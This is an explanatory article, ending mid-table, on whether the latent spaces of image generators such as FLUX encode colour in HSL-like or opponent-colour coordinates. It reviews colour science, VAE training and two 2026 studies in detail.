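# Do neural image generators learn the colour spaces that humans use?

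## Colour spaces, image autoencoders and what "natural coordinates" can mean

A colour space is a system of coordinates for colours. People with normal colour vision have three types of cone in the retina, so three numbers are enough to specify a colour, but they can be chosen in many ways. A screen uses amounts of red, green and blue. The colour picker in a drawing program usually offers hue, saturation and some version of brightness. Colour scientists tend to prefer a lightness axis and two axes that run between contrasting colours, such as red and green. Each system describes the same colours, and a computer can convert one into another.

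Neural networks that generate images must represent colour, but their developers do not specify how. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and most other current text-to-image generators work on a compressed code of the picture, which a separate network then turns into pixels. The space of these codes is called the latent space. In 2025 and 2026, several groups studied how colours are arranged in this space. They agree that colour takes up about three dimensions but disagree about what those dimensions are. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) interpret them as hue, saturation and lightness. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpret them as brightness and two opponent axes, each running between contrasting colours. Alternatively, the code may simply hold the red, green and blue values that went in, slightly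 stretched and skewed.

It is often hard to establish what a network represents because there is no independent measure of the thing represented. For example, there is no agreed scale for how formal a sentence is. Colour is unusually easy to study because an experimenter can fill an image with a single colour, whose three input values are known exactly, pass it through the network and record the resulting numbers. An ordinary image file allows about 16.7 million such colours, and the rival coordinate systems all have published formulas. Much of the dispute depends on what should count as a match between a network's coordinates and a human colour space, which is still an open question.

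### What the numbers in an image file mean

A triplet of red, green and blue values specifies a definite colour only once the red, green and blue themselves are defined. Meyer and Greenberg (1980) made this point about colour television, where the phosphors, the glowing materials on the inside of the screen, determine the directions of the RGB axes. Two monitors with different phosphors show different colours for the same values.

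The usual remedy today is sRGB, which *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet* (Stokes, Anderson and colleagues, 1996) proposed on behalf of Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft. sRGB fixes the three primaries, the white (a standard daylight of about 6500 kelvin) and the curve that links a stored value to an amount of light. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4*, a draft web standard, requires browsers to assume sRGB for any image that does not declare another colour space. "RGB values" in the literature on this subject therefore nearly always means stored sRGB values.

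The curve matters a good deal for what follows. With c for a stored value between 0 and 1, the corresponding amount of light is

light = c / 12.92, if c is at most 0.04045

light = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, otherwise

A stored value of 0.5 therefore gives only about 21% of the maximum light. Overall, the curve is close to a power of 2.2, the typical response of 1990s cathode-ray tubes (Hewlett-Packard's tests of many brands gave an average of 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2). It also happens to suit the eye. People notice small differences among dark tones much more readily than among bright ones, so equal steps in stored value look roughly equal, unlike equal steps in light. Stokes and colleagues calculated that if files stored light directly, a middle grey would fall at level 46 of 255, leaving so few levels for darker tones that people would see bands. They drew a still useful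 distinction between a linear working space for simulating light and a visually near-uniform one for compression and other operations that depend on how things look.

Engineers built an approximately human spacing of greys into the file format, and image networks receive the stored values. An encoder that only copied its input would therefore show the same spacing, so evenly spaced greys in a latent space are weak evidence that the network has learned anything about vision.

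### Hue, saturation and lightness

HSL is a rearrangement of RGB. If the cube of RGB values is stood on its black corner, white is directly above black and the greys form a vertical line between them. Red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta form a ring of six corners around that line. HSL describes each colour by its angle around the grey line, its height, and its distance from the line relative to the maximum possible at that height.

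Write max and min for the largest and smallest of the three stored values R, G and B. Then

L = (max + min) / 2

C = max − min

S = C / (1 − |2L − 1|)

where L is lightness, C is chroma (the plain distance from grey) and S is saturation. The formula for hue depends on which of the three values is the largest:

H = 60° × (G − B)/C, if R is the largest (add 360° if the result is negative)

H = 60° × (2 + (B − R)/C), if G is the largest

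H = 60° × (4 + (R − G)/C), if B is the largest

For the burnt orange with R = 0.8, G = 0.4 and B = 0.2, the largest value is 0.8 and the smallest is 0.2, so L = 0.5 and C = 0.6. The denominator for saturation is 1 − |2L − 1| = 1, so S = 0.6. Red is the largest value, so H = 60° × (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6 = 20°, a third of the way from red to yellow. For a grey, C is zero, so hue is undefined.

The cube narrows towards black and white, which leaves less room for colour there. If one plots C as the distance from the grey line and lightness as the height, the solid is a bicone, two cones joined at the base, with the full colours around the rim. Drawings of "HSL" as a bicone plot chroma rather than S. The formula for S divides C by the room available at each lightness, which stretches the bicone into a cylinder. As a result, some nearly colourless colours come out as fully saturated. A very pale yellow,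 (1, 1, 0.9), has S = 1, and so does (0.02, 0, 0), a red so dark that most people would call it black.

Joblove and Greenberg (1978) introduced the model in *Color spaces for computer graphics*. They observed that screens mix three primaries because human colour perception rests on three sensory systems, but that other coordinates are often more convenient. They meant their spaces for "user specification of color", that is, for people choosing colours at a terminal. In the same journal issue, Alvy Ray Smith described a sister model, HSV, whose third coordinate is the largest of the red, green and blue values. Smith wanted HSV to capture the painter's notions of tint, shade and tone, and *The RGYB Color Geometry* traces it to artists' models that are centuries old. Both conversions were fast enough for the hardware of the day.

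None of this involved measuring what people see. Pure blue and pure yellow both have an HSL lightness of 50%, although yellow looks far lighter. On CIELAB's lightness scale, described below, W3C puts them at 29.6 and 97.6 out of 100. They differ because HSL's formula doesn't weight the three primaries by their share of a white screen's luminance, which is about 72% for green, 21% for red and 7% for blue. (W3C's draft mistakenly describes HSL lightness as the mean of all three components, which would give 0.33 for blue and 0.67 for yellow.) HSL's hue angles don't match perceived differences either. The hues at 220° and 250° look much alike, while those at 50° and 80° look very different, yet each pair is 30° apart.

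Even so, the basic layout of HSL matches how people organise colours. *Tutorial on color science* (1986) reports that people who have to put a random set of colour chips in order naturally tend towards a cylinder with hue, saturation and brightness as its dimensions. The ring of hues and the grey axis through its middle are features of human colour experience, but in HSL the spacing along both comes from the screen's RGB values.

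### Colour spaces based on human vision

Systems that start from vision usually have opponent axes, but the word "opponent" covers at least three different things.

One sense of "natural coordinates" is physiological. The retina's long-, medium- and short-wave cones have overlapping sensitivities, and later cells combine their signals into sums and differences. In 1984, Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie recorded from cells in the macaque's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, and found that the colour-sensitive cells fall largely into two groups. One group responds to the difference between the long- and medium-wave cone signals, and the other to the difference between the short-wave signal and the sum of the other two. Together with a light–dark signal, these differences make up the cone-opponent axes.

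Another is phenomenological, based on how colours look, and a century older. In the 1870s, the German physiologist Ewald Hering noted that people readily describe a colour as reddish yellow or bluish green, but never as reddish green or yellowish blue. He concluded that red excludes green and blue excludes yellow, and that two opposed processes must cause this.

Then there is CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published in 1976 as a practical tool for industry. It starts from the CIE's earlier XYZ system of 1931, in which two lights look the same if their three numbers agree and in which Y is luminance. XYZ adds up the way light does. That makes it, as Lilley, in *Better than Lab?*, puts it, great for physical mixing and not perceptually uniform. CIELAB bends and subtracts the XYZ values:

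L* = 116 f(Y/Yn) − 16

a* = 500 [f(X/Xn) − f(Y/Yn)]

b* = 200 [f(Y/Yn) − f(Z/Zn)]

Here Xn, Yn and Zn are the values of the reference white, and f is the cube root, replaced by a straight line for very dark colours. The cube root approximates the eye's diminishing response to light, and the subtractions make a* and b* opponent axes. With the screen's own white as reference, the earlier burnt orange has L* of about 55, a* of about 37 and b* of about 46. The grey with a stored value of 0.5 has L* of about 53 out of 100, because the sRGB curve and the cube root largely cancel out.

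Santamaria and colleagues give a reason to expect opponent axes in any efficient visual system. Cone responses to natural scenes are strongly correlated, so transmitting them separately is wasteful. Removing the correlation leaves one luminance axis and two opponent axes, red–green and blue–yellow. They add that these axes closely match the directions Derrington and colleagues measured, and that CIELAB mirrors them. This is fair for the general arrangement of one light–dark axis and two colour axes, but less exact for the colours at the ends of those axes.

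| System | Light–dark axis | Colour axis nearest to red–green | Colour axis nearest to blue–yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-opponent | long- plus medium-wave cones | pinkish red to blue-green | violet to yellow-green |
| Hering | white to black | red to green | blue to yellow |
| CIELAB | L* | purplish red to greenish cyan | sky blue to mustard yellow |
| HSL, hues 180° apart | (max + min)/2 | red to cyan | blue to yellow |

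HSL has no colour axes in the proper sense, only opposite angles, and green to magenta is one of those too.

The differences are sizeable. W3C's coordinates for screen blue are a* = 68 and b* = −112, which give an angle of about 301°. The blue end of the b* axis is at 270°, so screen blue is about 31° away from it, towards purple. Screen yellow, at about 100°, is only about 10° from the yellow end. A report of a "blue–yellow axis" in a network is therefore vague unless it includes the colours at the two ends or the system used for comparison.

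CIELAB was also meant to make the distances between colours match the differences people see. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026), which uses human threshold data to test vision networks, summarises the history. In 1942 David MacAdam measured the smallest colour differences that an observer can detect. On the CIE's chromaticity diagram, a flat map of colours with brightness taken out, the colours that an observer cannot tell apart from a given colour fill an ellipse around it. The ellipses vary in size and direction across the diagram, so a step that is invisible among the greens can be obvious among the blues. Later datasets extended the result to surface colours under industrial viewing conditions, and one of them pooled more than 120 ellipses from 13 experiments.

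In a perfectly uniform space all these ellipses would become circles (or, with lightness included, spheres) of the same size, and the perceived difference between two colours would be the straight-line distance between them. CIELAB gets part of the way there. W3C lists its known faults. Differences between vivid colours come out too large. Lines of constant hue bend in the blue region, so that a strong blue turns visibly purple as its chroma falls. The CIE and others responded with successively more complicated formulas for the difference between two CIELAB colours, ending for now with CIEDE2000. Under standard viewing conditions it is

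ΔE00 = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H) ]

The three Δ terms are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, computed after a small adjustment to a*. Each is divided by a weight, S_L, S_C or S_H, that depends on where the two colours lie in the space. The chroma weight is 1 + 0.045 times the pair's average chroma. At a chroma of 60 it is 3.7, so a given change in chroma counts 3.7 times less than it would near grey. The last term tilts the ellipses in the blue region. A ΔE00 of about 1 is barely visible.

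CIEDE2000 defines distances between colours but has no axes of its own. No flat three-dimensional map reproduces those distances exactly, so a network with a flat colour space could match them only approximately. Oklab, a 2020 colour space derived by numerical optimisation, aims to avoid the need for corrections like CIEDE2000's. According to W3C, its hues and chromas are more even than CIELAB's, and colour difference in Oklab is measured as straight-line distance.

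### How a latent image generator works

The generators in question consist of two parts, which their developers train one after the other.

The first part is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns that grid back into an image. In Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, the grid is eight times smaller along each side, so each position represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels. Each position holds several numbers, called latent channels, ranging from 4 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL to 32 in FLUX.2. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, with three values per pixel, contains about 3.1 million numbers. FLUX.1's grid for the same image has 128 × 128 positions with 16 channels each, or about 262,000 numbers, a twelfth as many. The 16 numbers at each position have to encode everything worth keeping about the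 block, including edges and texture as well as colour.

"Variational" refers to a small amount of randomness added to the code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training the decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise. Because the decoder has to reconstruct images from these slightly noisy codes, training discourages the encoder from giving very different images nearly identical codes.

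Training minimises a sum of three penalties, which Pach and colleagues write as

L_rec + β L_reg + λ L_adv

The reconstruction term L_rec measures how much the decoded image differs from the original. The regularisation term L_reg is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It pulls the codes towards a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The adversarial term L_adv comes from an extra network that learns to tell reconstructions from real images, and the VAE is trained to fool it. Santamaria and colleagues put β, the weight on L_reg, at around one millionth in generators of this type, so accurate reconstruction counts for far more than matching the bell curve.

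No term in the training loss refers to hue, or to red against green, but human vision still influences training indirectly. Developers commonly compute the reconstruction penalty with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they cause in an image-classification network. The weights in LPIPS were fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Human vision also influences training through the sRGB curve and through the photographs, which people took and selected.

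After this stage the developers freeze the VAE and train a denoiser, the network that does the generating. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 it learns by flow matching. One takes the code z₀ of a real image and a grid of pure noise ε, and mixes them:

z_t = (1 − σ_t) z₀ + σ_t ε

with σ_t somewhere between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and a text describing the image, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from image to noise. To generate, it starts from noise alone and takes a few dozen small steps in the opposite direction. The older diffusion models mix with different proportions and predict the noise itself, but otherwise work along the same lines. At any stage one can subtract σ_t times the prediction from z_t and obtain an estimate of the finished code, which makes it possible to check what colour an object is going to have well before the picture is complete. At the end the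 frozen decoder turns the code into pixels.

Training the VAE fixes where each colour lies in the latent space. This happens before the denoiser is trained and uses no text, so a word such as "crimson" or a HEX code in a prompt can affect the image only through the denoiser.

### Principal components

A code with 16 channels is hard to visualise directly, so most studies of latent colour begin with principal component analysis. This method subtracts the average from all the points and finds the direction along which they vary the most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If the first three components account for nearly all the variance, the points lie close to a flat three-dimensional slice of the space, and one can plot them with little loss. Pach and colleagues applied this method to uniform-colour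 images in FLUX and named the resulting slice the Latent Color Subspace.

The codes of uniform-colour images depend on only three input numbers, ignoring effects at the image's borders, so they could hardly form anything with more than three dimensions. They could, however, form a curved three-dimensional sheet that winds through all 16 channels. Finding that three components capture all the variation in the codes is therefore informative, because it shows that the sheet is flat.

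The directions of the individual components are less informative than their number. Suppose that red, green and blue values each have variance 1 and that every pair of them has a correlation of 0.9. The first component is then the grey line, with equal parts of red, green and blue, and it accounts for 93% of the variance. The other two each have variance 0.1. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the remaining plane fits equally well, so small irregularities in the sample determine which pair the computer returns. Correlated RGB values alone should therefore produce a brightness axis followed by two colour axes, and the colours at the ends of those two axes may be close to accidental. The directions also depend on the choice of sample, because components follow variance. A set of test colours with many greys will give different directions from one with many vivid colours.

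### Five senses in which a colour space could be natural to a network

The claim that a network "uses" HSL or "has" opponent colours can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false. This section distinguishes five of these meanings, and later sections refer to them by number.

1. Its axes are single latent channels. One channel would carry lightness, say, and another would carry redness against greenness. This is simple to test: add a constant to one channel at every position, decode, and measure how the colour changed. There is some reason to expect such an alignment, because a VAE adds its noise to each channel separately, and earlier work that Santamaria and colleagues review found that this tends to line the channels up with the principal directions of the data. In image generators, with β around a millionth, the pressure in that direction is weak.

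2. Its axes are straight directions. A direction is a fixed recipe of channels, for example two parts of channel 3 minus one part of channel 11. If a colour axis is straight, the same step along it has the same effect on that coordinate whatever colour one starts from. HSL as a whole cannot pass this test even in principle, since hue is an angle and saturation a relative distance from the grey line. RGB can, and so can opponent axes. But if the stored red, green and blue values lie along straight directions, so does every weighted sum of them, including brightness and "red minus green". Straightness alone therefore cannot tell a linear copy of RGB from an opponent space that consists of such sums. A space like CIELAB, whose formulas are not linear in the stored values, would leave a trace in the form of curvature.

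3. Its arrangement is the same. The hues would form a ring in the right order, with greys in the middle and black and white at opposite ends. Distances and angles need not agree, much as a metro map keeps the order of the stations and distorts the distances between them. This is the least demanding of the five. HSL passes, CIELAB passes, and so does a plain RGB cube standing on its black corner, which means that finding a ring of hues does not favour any one of them.

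4. Its distances are the same. Two colours that look about equally different to people would have codes about equally far apart, everywhere in the space. Here the human standard is CIEDE2000 or the threshold data behind it. HSL is not a serious candidate, because its authors never fitted its distances to anything people see. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) keeps straight lines straight but can stretch one direction more than another, so a network could hold a perfectly straight copy of CIELAB and still get the distances badly wrong. The experimenter also has to decide how to measure the distance between codes, and a straight-line distance and an angle can give different answers.

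5. Later computation uses it. The decoder obviously reads colour from the code, or the picture would come out in the wrong colours. The open question concerns the denoiser. Its first layer can recombine the latent channels in any proportions, so a tidy colour axis in the VAE's code places no obligation on the network that comes after it. To show use in this sense, one has to look inside the denoiser, or intervene while it is running and check that the rest of the process responds as the proposed coordinates predict.

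## The case that the latent space is organised by hue, saturation and lightness

Pach and colleagues wanted an account of colour in FLUX.1 that would let someone predict a picture's colours from a half-finished code and change them deliberately. They propose that colour occupies a three-dimensional slice of the VAE's latent space, where hue is an angle, saturation is the distance from the line of greys, and lightness is the position along that line. They published this as a preprint in March 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

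### Finding the subspace

The analysis starts from 512 uniform-colour images, with colours drawn evenly from HSV, the sister model of HSL. The VAE's encoder turned each image into a grid of codes, and Pach and colleagues averaged the grid into a single vector z̄. They then ran a principal component analysis on these vectors, and the first three components accounted for 100% of the variance. If μ is the mean of all the vectors and the three columns of the matrix B are the component directions, the position of a colour in the slice is

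c = Bᵀ(z̄ − μ)

The first of the three coordinates runs from dark to light. The hues form a ring in the plane of the other two, with duller colours closer to the middle. The cloud of points is wide at medium lightness and narrows towards black and white, which is why the paper compares it to the HSL bicone.

Sampling HSV uniformly produces many dark colours. At an HSV value of 5%, every hue and saturation is nearly black, yet that layer gets as many samples as the brightest layer. This can tilt the components, but the rest of the method does not depend on their exact directions, because it uses the components only to find the slice and takes its axes from reference colours.

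A ring of hues around a grey axis is an arrangement in sense 3, and HSL shares it with CIELAB and plain RGB. The HSL reading becomes more specific and easier to test in the next step, which applies HSL's own formulas to the latent space to predict where every other colour lies.

### From eight colours to all the others

The reference colours, which Pach and colleagues call anchors, are the eight corners of the RGB cube: black, white and the six full hues red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. They encoded a plain image of each colour and recorded its position in the slice. They use three steps to calculate the HSL values of any other point c in the slice.

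Lightness comes from the straight line between the black anchor b and the white anchor w. With a = w − b for that line, one drops a perpendicular from c onto it and notes how far along it lands:

l = (c − b)·a / |a|²

c_L = b + l a

Here l is 0 at black and 1 at white, and c_L is the grey at the foot of the perpendicular.

Hue comes from the direction in which c lies as seen from c_L. The six hue anchors divide the full turn around the grey line into six sectors, and within a sector the formula interpolates. If c lies 40% of the way round from the red anchor to the yellow one, its hue is 40% of the way from 0° to 60°, or 24°. The anchors do not have to be 60° apart in the latent space. The same fraction, α, also marks a point on the straight edge between the two neighbouring anchors h_k and h_k+1:

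c_H = h_k + α (h_k+1 − h_k)

This point stands for the most vivid colour of that hue.

Saturation compares the distance of c from the grey line with the greatest distance that the model allows there:

s = |c − c_L| / ( |c_H − c_L| × (1 − |2l − 1|) )

The factor 1 − |2l − 1| makes the model a double cone. It is 1 at medium lightness, 0.5 at 25% or 75% lightness, and 0 at black and white.

To go from HSL to the latent space, one finds the grey c_L for the desired lightness and the vivid point c_H for the desired hue, and moves part of the way from one to the other:

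c = c_L + s (1 − |2l − 1|) (c_H − c_L)

This mapping is attractive because it is simple, consisting of the positions of eight anchor points (24 numbers) and some school geometry. It involved no training, and its predictions for every colour other than the anchors could be wrong. Pach and colleagues assume that each position in the subspace corresponds to exactly one HSL colour, and present the formulas as an approximation to that correspondence.

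### How a colour develops during generation

The mapping describes finished codes, but FLUX starts from noise and, in this study, runs for 50 steps. Reading a colour halfway through therefore requires knowing where an unfinished colour lies. The first example was a picture of yellow and blue checkered tiles. Its patches began as a single mixed cloud in the hue plane and gradually separated into blue, yellow and brown clusters.

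To measure the movement, they generated 26 pictures of plain walls, from "bright red" to "dark grey", and averaged each picture's code at every step. The shift α_t is the mean position of the 26 walls at step t, and the scale β_t is their average distance from that mean, calculated separately along each of the three components.

| Step | Scale along component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Share of final scale |
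|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | under 1% |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 26% |
| 30 | 2.19 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 44% |
| 40 | 3.35 | 2.59 | 3.55 | 68% |
| 50 | 4.94 | 3.84 | 5.24 | 100% |

At step 0 the codes are pure noise, so any differences between the walls after averaging are due to chance. Their codes then spread outwards, and the three scales grow almost exactly in proportion, so the pattern of colours keeps its shape as it expands. Its centre also moves, from about (2.3, −2.4, 0.4) to (3.2, −2.6, 2.8).

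Pach and colleagues interpret this in terms of HSL. Patches begin near mid-grey and move outwards, mostly along the saturation and lightness directions, so those two coordinates also indicate how far generation has progressed. For example, an unfinished vivid red lies roughly where a finished dull red would. However, flow matching should produce even growth in all directions whatever the code represents, because it trains the denoiser on mixtures in which the image's share rises steadily from zero to one. The wall statistics are therefore needed to correct colours read early in generation, but they are not further evidence for HSL.

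The correction itself is simple. Along each component, one subtracts the shift for the current step, divides by its scale, multiplies by the scale for step 50 and adds the shift for step 50:

ĉ = (c − α_t) / β_t × β_50 + α_50

After that, the eight-anchor mapping applies as if the picture were finished.

### Reading colours from unfinished codes

The mapping was tested as a way of reading colour by comparing its output at various steps with a shrunken copy of the final picture. The test images were the 26 walls and a set of pictures of single objects, with prompts from GenEval, a benchmark for how well generated images match their prompts. For comparison, the same unfinished codes were passed through FLUX's own decoder.

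The last step is the most informative about the mapping because nothing is left to forecast. The average error per patch was a ΔE00 of 14 on objects and 13 on walls. Even a difference of 13 is obvious when two colours are side by side. The mapping identifies a colour's general region well enough to produce a recognisable thumbnail of a Rubik's cube, but it does not recover the exact shade.

Some of the error on objects may come from texture. Texture can explain much less of the error on plain walls, most of which probably comes from the formulas. Santamaria and colleagues object that uniform-colour images show where colours lie but not how the code holds colour alongside the spatial content of real pictures. The results on the object set weaken this objection, because the mapping works almost as well on ordinary pictures as on plain walls.

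The most striking result is that the mapping was more accurate than the decoder at early steps. At step 10, with one average colour per picture, the mapping was off by a ΔE00 of 8 on both sets, while the decoder was off by 13 on objects and 20 on walls. By step 30 the decoder was more accurate, with errors of 6 on objects and 8 on walls, compared with 10 and 11 for the mapping. The paper attributes the mapping's early advantage to the decoder having been trained only on finished codes. Averaging over a whole picture also cancels most of the noise, and the wall statistics undo the shrinkage.

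This comparison favours the mapping, however, because the decoder received the unfinished code with no correction for the step. A stronger baseline would have decoded the estimate of the finished code that the denoiser's prediction provides at every step, as Santamaria and colleagues do in their own method. The wall test is also somewhat circular because the shift and scale statistics came from the same 26 walls, so the result on objects is better evidence. Still, the mapping needs only a few multiplications per patch, whereas the decoder has 50 million parameters.

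### Changing colours during generation

If the subspace controls colour, moving a code within it should change the colour of the finished picture but little else. Pach and colleagues tried two ways of moving the code.

The simpler method, called Type I, shifts all the patches to be changed by the same amount. It converts the target colour from HSL to a position in the slice, computes the patches' average position, and moves each patch by the difference. Type II converts each patch to hue, saturation and lightness, changes these values by the amounts that bring their average to the target, and converts the results back. In the latent space, this rotates the patches around the grey line, moves them towards or away from it, and slides them along it.

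According to the paper, a plain shift suits the early stages of generation and an HSL adjustment suits the late ones. Early on, the patches do not yet have colours of their own, and their spread reflects possibilities that are still open. Drawing them together would destroy variety that the picture needs, and rotating a cloud centred on grey hardly moves its average. Late in the process, each patch has a definite colour, and the differences between patches form the object's texture and shading, which an HSL adjustment is meant to preserve.

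Their trials mostly bore this out. Type I washed out texture when they applied it as late as step 10, and at step 50 it produced what looked like a thin film of colour on the surface. Type II had little effect at step 3. They therefore blended the two in proportions that follow the generator's own schedule of noise and image:

ĉ* = γ_t ĉ′ + (1 − γ_t) ĉ″

where ĉ′ is the Type I result and ĉ″ the Type II result. The blend worked best between steps 8 and 10, and the measured results all come from step 9. At that point the walls had reached only about 11% of their final spread, so once the result is scaled back to the current step, the actual displacement is small. The denoiser then has 41 more steps in which to clean up artefacts and the sharp edges between patches. To recolour one object and not the whole picture, the authors take an outline from the denoiser's cross-attention, which links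 words in the prompt to regions of the image.

They measured success with GenEval's colour task, which checks whether an object has the colour named in the prompt, and with a finer test of their own, PRECISE. PRECISE compares the object's average colour with the target across 4,080 pictures, made from 20 objects, 51 target colours and 4 random starts for each combination.

| Method | GenEval accuracy | ΔE00 | Hue error | Saturation error | Lightness error |
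|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour given | 9% | 40 | 90° | 48% | 21% |
| Colour named in the prompt | 79% | 25 | 41° | 31% | 14% |
| Subspace change, object only | 70% | 17 | 24° | 29% | 8% |
| Subspace change, whole picture | 73% | 21 | 26° | 26% | 12% |

Every column except the first refers to PRECISE. The 90° hue error in the top row is what random guessing would give. Both versions of the subspace change came closer to the target colour than naming that colour did, and the difference was clearest in hue.

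The jump from 9% to more than 70% is strong evidence that the subspace is causal. The prompt was the same in both conditions and did not mention a colour, so the displacement must have produced the difference. The advantage over prompting is harder to interpret, because the intervention received the exact target values while the prompts used names such as "Dark Chartreuse" or "Spring Green". "Spring Green" could describe many greens besides #00FF7F, so part of the gap in ΔE00 and hue reflects the vagueness of colour names.

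The intervention came closer on nearly uniform pictures, such as close-ups of a wall, a rug or a clear sky, with a ΔE00 of 9, a hue error of 11° and a lightness error of 3%. In a separate comparison using 300 pictures in 15 basic colours, the object-only version reached a ΔE00 of 14. Generating 50 pictures from a prompt with the colour name and keeping the closest match gave 21, and ColorPeel, which trains separately for every new colour, gave 31.

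The intervention also preserved the objects' shapes better than a change of prompt did. The overlap between the outlines of the recoloured and original objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for the object-only version of the intervention and 0.60 for the prompt change. The intervention also did better on three measures of image similarity, all applied to greyscale copies so that colour would not count. However, changing the colour word in a prompt slightly alters the whole generation, so a prompt change is fairly easy to outperform on these measures.

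These experiments do not test a rival set of coordinates. A plain shift uses HSL only to look up the target, and any reasonably accurate map from colours to positions in the slice could supply the target. Type II does use the geometry of HSL, and the blend kept more texture than the plain shift alone. But without a comparison to the same adjustment in, say, CIELAB coordinates, it is unclear whether HSL contributed anything that another cylindrical arrangement would not have.

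### The trouble with saturation

The intervention controls hue and lightness well, but for saturation it is barely more accurate than naming the colour in the prompt. The average saturation error on PRECISE is 29% when the intervention is applied only to the object and 26% when applied to the whole picture, compared with 31% for the prompt. Even on the nearly uniform pictures, where lightness was almost perfect, saturation was off by 25%.

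PRECISE contains twelve hues in four variants each, plus black, grey and white. The table breaks down the saturation errors by type of colour, and its last column gives the ΔE00 of the object-only version.

| Variant (red as example) | HSL lightness, saturation | Colour named | Object only | Whole picture | ΔE00, object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright (#FF0000) | 50%, 100% | 35% | 15% | 11% | 16 |
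| Muted (#BF4040) | 50%, 50% | 18% | 14% | 18% | 16 |
| Light (#FF7F7F) | 75%, 100% | 38% | 45% | 42% | 17 |
| Dark (#7F0000) | 25%, 100% | 37% | 42% | 32% | 19 |

The error is small for colours of medium lightness, whether vivid or muted. It roughly triples for light and dark colours, and for these the object-only version does worse than naming the colour.

One possible explanation is that HSL saturation is a poor measure of colourfulness near black and white, where even nearly colourless colours can count as fully saturated. The effect is milder for the light and dark test colours, which are only halfway between middle lightness and white or black. Their maximum chroma is half that of colours at middle lightness, so the same shortfall in chroma produces twice the saturation error. The last column gives this explanation some support. The saturation error triples between bright and light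 colours, but the visible error, measured by ΔE00, rises only from 16 to 17.

Doubling 15% gives only 30%, but the observed errors are above 40%. If the measure were the main cause, we would also expect it to raise the error for pictures with colours named in the prompt, yet their error hardly changes between bright, light and dark targets.

Alternatively, the double cone may be the wrong shape, or the formulas may place colours wrongly within it. The RGB cube provides a way to check this without a neural network. HSL holds there by definition, so a correct mapping between HSL and positions should make no errors. The light red (1, 0.5, 0.5), for example, has a lightness of 75% and a saturation of 100%. The mapping starts from the grey (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and moves halfway towards pure red, (1, 0, 0). This gives (0.875, 0.375, 0.375), which has a lightness of 62.5% and a saturation of 67%.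 The dark red (0.5, 0, 0) becomes (0.625, 0.125, 0.125), also with a saturation of 67%. The result is the same for every hue. The mapping is exact for bright and muted colours, which have a lightness of 50%.

The formula moves colours in the wrong direction. It goes from the chosen grey towards a vivid colour of medium lightness, which makes light colours too dark and dark colours too light. HSL would add the displacement from *mid-grey* to the vivid colour, which leaves lightness unchanged. The misplaced light red has the correct chroma, 0.5, but its saturation falls because the formula has moved it to a lightness where a higher chroma is possible. The two explanations therefore overlap, since HSL's definition of saturation turns an error in lightness into a larger error in saturation.

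If FLUX's subspace were shaped like the RGB cube, this flaw alone would add about 33 percentage points of saturation error for light and dark colours and none for the others. The observed increases for light and dark colours, relative to bright ones, are 30 and 27 points in the object-only version and 31 and 21 points in the whole-picture version. These are close to the prediction, although the calculation ignores the network entirely. But the same calculation predicts an average lightness error of about 6% over the 51 colours, and the measured error on the nearly uniform pictures was 3%. The denoiser may correct some of the displacement in the remaining steps, or the real subspace may differ from the cube. The errors of 11–18% for bright and muted colours must also have another source, because the mapping is exact for those colours.

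Reading colours has a related problem, because the mapping assumes that all six vivid hues project onto the middle of the black–white line. In the RGB cube, yellow projects two thirds of the way up, so the formula would give pure yellow a lightness of 67% and an impossible saturation of 150%. It would give the light red a saturation of only 61%. Such errors probably explain part of the remaining discrepancy on finished pictures of plain walls.

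The evidence therefore suggests that the errors come mainly from a poor fit of the cone formulas, and that HSL's definition of saturation makes them look worse than they are to the eye. This weakens the claim that the eight-anchor mapping describes the subspace accurately. However, neither the subspace itself nor the finding that moving a code within it changes the picture's colour depends on those formulas.

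### How far the claim goes

The paper's wording is more careful than the label "HSL" suggests. The abstract describes a structure "reflecting Hue, Saturation, and Lightness", and the conclusion refers to an HSL-like bicone. Pach and colleagues claim to be the first to show that colour occupies a three-dimensional subspace of FLUX's latent space. They also claim that their interpretation is accurate enough to predict colours and can be used to control them causally. They do not claim that equal steps in the subspace look equal to people, or that anything in human vision led the network to HSL.

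The reading and intervention results all concern a single generator, FLUX.1.

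## The case that it is organised by brightness and opponent colours

Pach and colleagues describe a ring of hues by an angle and a distance from the centre. One can also describe it by two axes that cross at grey, each running between contrasting colours. If any pair of axes would work equally well, this is only a change of coordinates. Santamaria and colleagues make the stronger claim that the latent space has particular colour axes. Their argument, which comes from research on the eye, is that photographs have these axes and an efficient encoder should find them.

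### Removing correlation from colour signals

When a cloud covers the sun, a meadow reflects less light of every wavelength, and the signals from all three types of cone fall together. The signals are therefore partly redundant, and the efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory systems remove such redundancy. In 1983 Buchsbaum and Gottschalk applied this hypothesis to model spectra. They looked for weighted sums of the cone signals that are uncorrelated with one another, and so derived the luminance axis and the two opponent axes.

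The same calculation works for the red, green and blue values of a picture. Suppose that these are their variances (on the diagonal) and covariances over many pixels:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
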